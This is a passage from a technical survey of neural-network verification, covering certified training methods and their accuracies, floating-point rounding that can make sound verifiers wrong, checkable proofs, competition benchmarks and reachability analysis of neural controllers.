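|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 (1.70) | −0.5 (0.97) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 (0.97) | 0 (0.69) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 (0.69) | 0.25 (0.58) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.47) | 0.5 (0.47) |

Gradient steps on either loss push w towards 0, where both bounds are exact. The original network was equally robust, but the new one is easy to certify. However, the new network ignores x2. At the input (0, 1) the original network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0, so if that difference helped to tell the classes apart, the new network is less accurate. The triangle bound pushes w half as hard as IBP does and certifies any w below 0.5, while IBP needs w below 0.25. Training with the tighter bound should therefore preserve more accuracy.

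### Raising epsilon gradually

Starting at the full ε rarely works. In a deep network with random weights, interval bounds can be hundreds of times too wide, and the loss then reflects mostly their width. Gowal and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by starting at ε = 0, where the intervals are single points, and raising ε slowly to its target. They also mixed in the ordinary loss:

κ·(loss on the original image) + (1 − κ)·(loss from the bound),

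with κ starting at 1 and falling as ε rises. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the ramp-up took hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data.

Gowal and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy than more elaborate methods had achieved, although they used the loosest bound available. Later work kept the bound and improved the training. In 2021, Shi and colleagues chose starting weights that stop the intervals from growing from layer to layer, and added a penalty that controls how many neurons are on or off. They also normalised the values entering each ReLU. These changes shortened the ramp-up. The results of Shi and colleagues appear in Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrains the main methods under equal conditions. With IBP they certified 93.1 per cent of MNIST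 test images at ε = 0.3 and 35.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps.)

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations certified more images on a fixed MNIST network with ordinary training, as expected. But when they trained the same architecture with each relaxation, IBP did better than tighter methods such as DeepZ and CROWN. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports the same pattern for DeepPoly, which has lower certified and standard accuracy than IBP.

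The proposed explanation is that tight bounds produce a loss that gradient steps cannot minimise well. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to discontinuity and sensitivity, and Lee and colleagues, also in 2021, attribute it to a lack of smoothness.

Discontinuity is easy to produce by hand. Add a bias b to both neurons of the running example and subtract 2·x1, so that the margin is

ReLU(x1 + x2 + b) + ReLU(x1 − x2 + b) − 2·x1.

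For b near 0, its true minimum is 2b. The slope that CROWN picks for each neuron's lower line switches from 0 to 1 at b = 0:

| b | True minimum | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |

CROWN is never worse than IBP here, and it is exact for b = 0.1. But its bound jumps by about 2 at b = 0 and is flat just below 0, so the gradient with respect to b is zero there even though a slightly larger b would certify the input. If b is just above 0, a small update driven by another image can push it below 0 and undo the certificate. IBP's bound is loose on both sides of 0 but does not jump.

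A continuous bound can also mislead training. Without the term −2·x1, the true minimum is 0 for every b from −2 to 1, and IBP returns exactly 0 over this range. The slope of DeepZ's lower line changes with b, and its bound is (b² + b − 2)/2, which falls to −1.125 at b = −0.5. Training would push b down if it is below −0.5 and up if it is above, even though the true minimum stays the same. Sensitivity refers to this kind of extra bending. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* treats it as a rough indicator of how many local minima the loss has. The bending compounds in a deep network because slopes in one layer affect the intervals in the next.

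If the shape of the loss is what hinders training, smoothing the loss should help. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. Smoothing the CROWN bound in the table directly, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on b, gives about −1.67 at b = −0.1, −0.92 at b = 0 and −0.10 at b = 0.1. The bound now rises gradually instead of jumping, so gradient steps can increase it. However, estimating the average takes many bound computations, and the smoothed value is no longer a bound for any particular network.

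The title of the smoothing paper claims that smoothing makes tight relaxations trainable. If it does, that would support the explanation, since smoothing changes the shape of the loss but not the relaxation. Smoothing has not displaced IBP, though. Mao and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the smoothing paper in *CTBENCH*, still call the box relaxation the most effective one for training. In a separate paper on multi-neuron relaxations, they suggest designing training methods for those tighter bounds. Such methods would presumably run into the same difficulties.

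The paradox also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a CROWN pass only for the output. When *CTBENCH* tuned both methods equally, CROWN-IBP certified 57.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.0 for IBP, and 22.1 per cent on TinyImageNet, compared with 19.8. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified fewer images than IBP, 32.6 per cent compared with 35.3. Slightly tighter bounds can therefore help, at least when the perturbations are small.

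### Giving up a sound loss

The most successful recent methods still use interval arithmetic in training but reduce how strongly it constrains the weights. Their loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This is acceptable because a separate verifier certifies the network after training, and the verifier is sound whatever loss the network was trained with.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set. An attack first searches for a bad input, and IBP then bounds the network on a small box around it. In the running example, a box of radius 0.2 centred at (0.8, 0) gives an interval bound of 2.4, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the 4 that IBP gives for the whole set. If the attack stops at (0.4, 0) instead, the bound is 1.6, which is below the true maximum and so is not a valid bound for the whole set. For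 CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals by a constant factor before each ReLU, which further weakens the regularisation.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues (2024), mixes two losses:

α·(interval loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss).

The true worst-case loss is at least the attack loss and at most the interval loss, so for each image some α between 0 and 1 makes the mixture equal to it, but that α is unknown. With the correct score at 2.5 and w = 1, the interval loss is 1.70 and the attack loss at (1, 0) is 0.47, so the mixture for α = 0.1 is 0.60. This is below ln 2 but does not certify the image, because the mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss. A proof requires a tighter verifier, such as branch and bound.

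A third method, TAPS, divides the network instead of the loss. It uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss partly cancels the attack's underestimate. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

*CTBENCH* offers some evidence about why these methods work. Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness, or how closely IBP's boxes match the best possible ones, in networks trained by each method. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0. IBP alone would be a poor verifier for these networks, but their accuracy seems to come from the extra freedom in their weights. At large ε this pattern does not hold, and reducing the pressure toward tightness can lower certified accuracy.

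The networks still suit branch and bound, because few of their neurons switch on or off within the perturbation set. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many switching neurons, as measured by sampling, as networks trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Having fewer switching neurons also helps exact solvers, as Salman and colleagues noted for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

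### Current accuracies and what they cost

The table gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent. All rows but the last two come from *CTBENCH*, whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025. The last two are for networks that Ladner and colleagues describe in the report on the 2026 competition. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so accuracy on it is low even with ordinary training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
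|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| PGD attacks | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026, wider network | 85.4 / 60.3 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 41.9 / 28.4 |

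The "about 0" entries are based on little evidence. Mao and colleagues tried to certify ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. That result would not be surprising even if the true certified accuracy were 20 per cent.

Progress since IBP depends on perturbation size. At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH* certifies 8 percentage points more images than IBP and classifies 11 points more correctly. At ε = 8/255, it certifies only 13 more of the 10,000 test images, and almost all of the gain is in standard accuracy. Some of the progress reported earlier came from badly tuned baselines. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified error was 8.2 per cent higher than the best method's, but with equal tuning the difference shrank to 2.5 per cent.

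Better verifiers can't raise these certified accuracies much. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack exceeds its certified accuracy by 3.3 points at ε = 2/255, by 0.6 at 8/255 and by 0.8 on TinyImageNet. True robust accuracy lies between the two, so most of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the networks themselves.

Compared with ordinary training, the standard-width 2026 networks lose 8 points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 34 points at 8/255 and 7 points on TinyImageNet. The loss is very small on an easy task such as MNIST, where MTL-IBP reaches 99.2 per cent at ε = 0.1 and ordinary training reaches 99.5. Part of the loss comes from training for robustness at all, but adversarial training also aims for robustness and loses less accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the PGD-trained network classifies 78.7 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 35.9 per cent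 under attack, while the SABR network classifies 52.7 and 36.1 per cent. The SABR network therefore has 26 points less standard accuracy for almost the same resistance to known attacks, but it allows robustness to be proved.

Researchers can partly choose how much accuracy to give up. At ε = 2/255, the wider 2026 network has higher standard accuracy than the narrower one but lower certified accuracy, so neither is better overall. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They searched for these fronts automatically, tuning every setting at once and screening candidates with a fast incomplete verifier. Many of the resulting networks beat published ones on both measures. SABR generally did best at high standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.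 Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that recent advances are much smaller than claimed, especially at larger ε.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses distillation to try to recover accuracy, training a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one. Adding distillation to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, raised standard accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than 2 points and raised certified accuracy slightly. Distillation did not significantly improve SABR or MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

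### The 2026 competition benchmark

The competition benchmark challenging_certified_training_2026 uses the 2026 networks in the table. Kaulen proposed it because verifying such networks had become a bottleneck. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3 per cent at ε = 8/255 to 14.3 per cent for the wider CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255.

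Timeouts count as failures to certify, which affects the comparison between the two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. If every timed-out image were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent and the narrower one's 72.6 per cent. The wider network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower.

The benchmark contains ten queries per network. Two took α,β-CROWN less than 10 seconds in the earlier runs, two took 10 to 100 seconds, three took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three timed out. Hard queries are thus heavily over-represented, and the average time limit in the competition was only six minutes. These are the results for the 60 queries:

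| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most queries, even though the selection favours its rivals in one respect by including 18 queries on which it had already failed. SuperSimple, which never splits, found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but found no proofs.

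## When a sound verifier is wrong about the running network

The proofs in the preceding sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A "robust" answer about a network in use therefore depends on three separate claims:

- The method's bound is valid for the network in exact arithmetic.
- The verifier's program still outputs a valid bound after rounding its own calculations.
- The bound also holds for the outputs that the network produces on the machine where it runs.

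Arguments such as the induction for IBP establish only that the bound is valid in exact arithmetic.

### One sum, two failures

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision (32 bits) and 53 in double precision (64 bits). Between 2^24 and 2^25, single precision can represent only even whole numbers, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

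2^24 + 1 − 2^24,

which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision when added from left to right.

Suppose this sum is a network's output. A verifier that works in single precision computes an upper bound of 0 and wrongly concludes that the output never exceeds 0.5, when the exact output is 1. A verifier that works in double precision correctly proves that the exact output is above 0.5, but the proof fails for the running network if it uses single precision and outputs 0.

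The order of the additions can cause the same failure. In single precision, evaluated from left to right, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1, but 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. A verifier that uses the first order therefore disagrees with a network that uses the second. Users rarely choose the order. It depends on the hardware, software library and batch size (how many inputs the network processes at once), and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run.

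### Early attacks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the Gurobi solver. They first proved that if a continuous network is robust at some input but doesn't put every input in the same class, it also has inputs where the smallest margin over the perturbation set is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. When the margin is small enough, rounding can decide the class.

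Jia and Rinard changed the brightness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found some that MIPVerify reported as robust, although the network running in PyTorch, a standard software library, classified an allowed variation differently. PyTorch has several ways of computing a convolution, and each rounds differently, so they had to search separately for each one. They also constructed networks for which CROWN gave wrong results.

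In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors inside a verifier's solver. They hid a backdoor in a network, so that a trigger in the input changed the prediction, but the verifier still reported the network as robust. When Szász and colleagues later ran ten verifier configurations on this network, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which rely on numerical optimisation, wrongly reported it as robust. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the double-precision versions of β-CROWN did not make this error.

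### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point. They call it practically sound if it correctly bounds every output that the network can produce in its deployment environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order varies at random, the bounds must cover every output with a probability above zero.

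Safety in exact arithmetic and safety in use don't imply each other. A network can be unsafe in exact arithmetic but safe in use, for example if the only counterexamples are points that the number format can't represent.

Szász and colleagues study IBP on the simplest possible case, a sum of constants. They assume outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). The exact sum then lies in IBP's interval, whatever order IBP adds in. For the executed sum, they prove something weaker:

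- IBP's lower bound is valid if IBP adds in an order that gives the smallest result the environment can produce.
- Its upper bound is valid if IBP adds in an order that gives the largest.

If the environment always uses one known order of addition, IBP can use the same order and both bounds hold, but otherwise they can fail. In single precision, adding 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right with outward rounding gives the interval [0, 2], because 2^24 + 1 lies between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. This interval contains both possible results, 0 and 1. Subtracting first involves no rounding and gives [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that adding from left to right can produce.

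Szász and colleagues prove that such misses are possible in any environment that allows every order, whichever standard rounding mode it uses. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't fix this, because it doesn't always give the smallest result. They suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard. DeepPoly and CROWN have the same weakness, since they evaluate their final linear formulas with interval arithmetic.

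### Networks that change with their environment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust and added neurons that respond to the precision or the order of additions. In certain environments, these neurons change the network's predictions, and its accuracy falls from 98.11 per cent to 0.11 per cent.

They ran the precision networks in single and double precision, and the three order networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each. In the table, a configuration counts as wrong if it proved any image robust.

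| Network | Environments where predictions change | Configurations that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a graphics processor, Order1's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when the batch size increased from one to ten. All the verifiers detected the problem in Order1, whose exact version already gives the changed predictions.

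Order2 is the clearest evidence that the order of additions matters. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN certified images for a network that misclassifies nearly every image in one of the tested environments. The other four configurations avoided the error, but Szász and colleagues consider this luck because their theorems give those methods no guarantee either.

The Order3 result is weaker, because no tested environment changed that network's predictions. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should still catch such networks, since it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. The precision networks caused failures in a real environment, but only at a precision the verifier was not using. A user who knows the deployment format could at least run the verifier in that format.

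All these attacks require someone to tamper with the network's weights. They don't show how often rounding produces false proofs for ordinary networks.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier from Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025). The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change with Euclidean distance, and certifies an input if its margin exceeds L·ε. It works in exact fractions and its code has been formally verified, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

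Murray ran three kinds of search on single-precision networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10:

- Among all single-precision inputs, he found 30 false certificates for each network, but only at radii from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6.
- Among ordinary images with 8-bit pixels, at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found none.
- He then altered the biases so that the exact function stayed almost the same but the rounding errors grew about a million times larger. At the standard radii, he found 24 false certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10.

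The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. Of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10, 7.9 per cent were false. The counts of false certificates are minimums, because the searches can miss counterexamples.

Rounding therefore seems to matter little for these ordinary networks at useful radii, but it can matter a lot for a network from an untrusted source. The original certifier doesn't distinguish between them, because L doesn't depend on the biases.

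### Adding rounding error to the certificate

A larger L wouldn't solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray adds separate error terms instead. His certifier accepts x if

computed margin at x > L·ε + E1 + E2,

where E1 bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E2 bounds it at every input in the perturbation set. The argument goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, from there to the exact margin at any allowed input, and finally to the computed margin at that input. These steps cost at most E1, L·ε and E2.

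The error bounds come from a standard result. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounded operation, which is 2^−24 in single precision. Apart from a tiny term for results close to zero, a computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

This holds for every order of addition. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the formula gives an error of at most about 6, so the computed result lies between −5 and 7, a range that includes both 0 and 1. Murray applies the formula layer by layer, carrying earlier errors forward and checking that no number becomes too large for the format.

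He compared the method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors and also accounts for rounding. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Test set | Lipschitz, exact | Lipschitz, with rounding | Lipschitz, with measurements | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
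| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

The version with measurements also runs the network once in double precision. The difference between the two runs at x, plus a small allowance for errors in double precision, gives a tighter E1. E2 covers inputs that the certifier never runs, so the certifier bounds it indirectly. It measures how large each layer's values are at x and adds the most that any allowed change to the input could increase them. This usually gives smaller upper bounds on the values, and therefore on their rounding errors, than the worst-case calculation.

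The Lipschitz method loses at most 3 percentage points on four of the five test sets when it accounts for rounding. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 because the inputs are large compared with the radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. An EMNIST network with the same hidden layers loses less than one point.

All five networks had Lipschitz-based training, which favours the Lipschitz method. But GPUPoly had the advantage that it had to certify only a box inside the Lipschitz method's ball, and that Murray deliberately undercounted its rounding errors. With its own single-precision setting, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five networks. The Lipschitz method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor.

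Murray's certifier accepts nothing at the standard radii on the networks with altered biases, and it certifies nothing in half precision (16 bits). It would probably also reject the order-dependent networks, because the large numbers they rely on make the error bound large, but Murray did not test them. Its guarantee assumes standard rounding rules, so it doesn't cover hardware that departs from them. Murray checked the theorems in Rocq, a proof-checking system, but the Python program that applies them is unverified.

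Mixed-integer solvers can also account for the network's rounding. FMIPVerify, from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), does this, but Murray notes that its tests used images of only 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his.

### Fixed-point networks

Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. A fixed-point network stores each value as a whole-number multiple of a small step, such as 1/256. Adding these values involves no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as the totals fit in the available bits. Multiplication may still require rounding, but the error has a fixed limit.

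Jia and Rinard suggested fixed-point networks as a solution, and Szász and colleagues describe fixed-point arithmetic as a path to practical soundness. The verifier then has to check the fixed-point network, because converting the weights changes the outputs and a proof about the original network may not hold for the converted one.

### Outward rounding in practice

Accounting for rounding in the network doesn't help if the verifier's own calculations are wrong. Outward rounding addresses this, but it slows verifiers down and isn't available everywhere. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Tsao and Talbot report that PyRAT uses outward rounding on CPUs but not on GPUs, because PyTorch doesn't let programs choose the rounding direction on GPUs.

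Tsao and Talbot tested several verifiers on nine queries with known answers, after switching off the attacks that usually find counterexamples first. α,β-CROWN wrongly reported "robust" on two queries, and so did PyRAT on a graphics processor. With outward rounding, PyRAT gave no wrong answers but solved only one query within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, although their test doesn't rule out other bugs. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN used different settings and an attack, and made no mistakes on the benchmark these queries come from.

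Their own tool, JET, uses outward rounding on both kinds of processor. It also gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two queries, both by finding counterexamples. The experiment therefore did not test whether its proofs are correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be simple because it doesn't have to find the proof. For linear constraints, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a standard form called a Farkas certificate. Like a dual bound, it gives each inequality a non-negative weight, but the weighted sum has to be a contradiction.

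In the running example, weights of 1 on three inequalities gave y1 + y2 ≤ 3. A counterexample for the threshold 3.5 would also need −y1 − y2 ≤ −3.5. Adding this to the first inequality with a weight of 1 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so no counterexample exists. The checker does this addition in exact fractions. It doesn't matter whether the solver rounded while looking for the weights, since the checker rejects weights that don't produce a contradiction.

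The checker also has to confirm that the inequalities follow from the network. Branch and bound needs a certificate for every case, so the proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou and tested them on 113 aircraft queries that Marabou had reported as UNSAT. Some of the proofs were incorrect, although all the answers were right. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so an error there could go unnoticed. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs, which makes them about ten times smaller on several benchmarks and should make them quicker to check.

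A checked proof covers one answer, while the proof of Tobler and colleagues' certifier covers every answer it gives. Both proofs apply to the network in exact arithmetic, so neither would have prevented the false certificates that Murray found.

### Planted counterexamples

Benchmarks can expose bugs in verifiers that don't output proofs. When no tool finds a counterexample for a hard query, the correct answer may be unknown. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by training networks to misclassify chosen points while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly. A verifier that reports "robust" for a query with one of these planted counterexamples is wrong, even though attacks rarely find them.

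The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing it is only limited evidence of soundness, since a verifier may have bugs that these networks don't trigger. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version for the 2025 competition. Every query in that version has a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues explain in the competition report. A developer who knows this can prevent wrong answers by making the tool never return "robust" there, so the test works best when tools treat the benchmark like any other.

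### Checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition

A counterexample also needs checking, because rounding can determine whether it violates the property. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, which could change the query. In the running example, the maximum output is 2, so the property that the output never exceeds 2.00005 holds. But if each input may leave the box by 10^−4, the point (1.0001, 0) is allowed and gives an output of 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both could count as correct.

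Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained networks, and check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and shows that any "robust" answer to the query is wrong.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered "robust".

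Putting near misses in a separate class avoids penalizing tools that find a real counterexample close to the boundary, where rounding in the reference run may move the output to the other side. It also avoids penalizing tools that have proved the property when a counterexample works only with a tolerance.

Fixing the software version makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle borderline cases. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its output can violate a property that holds in exact arithmetic. In principle, a correct proof about the exact network could therefore count as a wrong answer.

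## Where a one-sided answer is enough

A one-sided bound can support a decision if the user has an acceptable fallback for when the verifier returns "unknown". Suppose a factory sorts parts with an image classifier and sends each image to an inspector unless the verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes its label. With a looser bound, the inspector has to check more images, but every image that skips inspection has still been proved robust.

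The verifier in this example receives only the image that arrives, which someone may already have altered by up to ε. It can still check every point within ε of that image. The original is one of those points, so a proof shows that the original would have received the same label, though that label may be wrong. An attacker can also overload the inspector by altering images so that the proofs fail.

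The rule fails if the fallback is unsafe or comes too late. It also fails if the user proceeds even after the verifier returns "unknown", because its answer then has no effect on the decision.

### Neural controllers

A neural controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a car, and chooses an action that changes the state. It then reads the new state and acts again. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

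next state = x + δ·(F(x) + B·u(x) + e),

where F describes the physics, u is the network, the matrix B applies its output to the state, e is a bounded disturbance and δ is the length of the step.

A reachability verifier starts with a set that contains every allowed initial state. For each later step, it computes a set that contains every state the system could then be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over those steps. If one does, the system may still be safe, because it may never reach the unsafe states in that set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier must find a set that lies entirely inside the goal region.

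The errors accumulate because each set is the starting point for the next. One example has a single state x between −1 and 1, the controller u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) and the update x + u(x)/2. The controller outputs −x, so every step halves the distance from zero. Interval arithmetic treats x and u(x) as unrelated, so if x lies in [−r, r], it bounds u(x) by [−r, r] and the next state by [−1.5r, 1.5r].

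| Step | True largest distance from 0 | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

If states beyond 5 are unsafe, the verifier can prove safety for only three steps, even though the system settles quickly. Linear bounds keep track of how u(x) depends on x. With the best slopes, the upper bound on the next state is x/4 + r/4, which is at most r/2, so linear bounds give the exact range at every step.

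The verifier introduces a second error when it stores each set as a box. If the system rotates the set, the box grows even when the bounds on each coordinate are exact, as it did for the stack of reflections under IBP.

CLIPPER, the verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, first bounds the states with boxes. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER computes tighter bounds as linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances, which preserves links across time steps. It also encloses the physics between linear functions, so one backward pass can cover both the physics and the network. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of a state at some step. On two test problems, splitting at intermediate steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start, with the same number of cases.

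Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH competition for verifying control systems, converted to discrete time steps. They count ten as solved, but for four of those, the specification doesn't hold and CLIPPER only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that do hold, and CORA, the strongest competing tool, proved five. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on the car-following problem, compared with 60 for CORA, but it took 79 seconds on a steering problem that CORA proved in 13. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA does better on the steering problem because its sets can rotate with the vehicle's heading, while CLIPPER's boxes can't.

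The 2026 competition used the original continuous-time physics. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several queries. The number of queries reported differs between tools, so the counts can't be used to rank them.

| Tool | Queries reported | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
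| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

(For one of immrax's two refutations, the report's text describes a proof instead.)

No tool proved the property in the spacecraft-docking benchmark as specified, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time", much like the bound in the table for the one-state example. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of initial speeds.

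A natural fallback is to let the network take over only from states in the proved set and use a simpler, trusted controller elsewhere. This works only if the proved set is large enough to be useful. On the cart-pole benchmark, CORA proved a set with 40 per cent of the original width in each of four dimensions, which is under 3 per cent of the volume. JuliaReach's set for the quadrotor had a hundredth of the original width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume, so the simpler controller would fly the aircraft nearly all the time. CORA proved the full quadrotor set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes.

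Training can also reduce how often the fallback is needed. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same task, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. All the competition's controllers are small, with at most about 1,000 neurons.

### Bounds on feature attributions

A feature attribution divides a network's output among its input features. In SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, v(S) is the network's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the others take values from background data. The SHAP value of a feature is a weighted average of how much adding it to S changes v(S), taken over all sets S that don't contain it. With n features there are 2^(n−1) such sets, so most software estimates the value from a sample of them.

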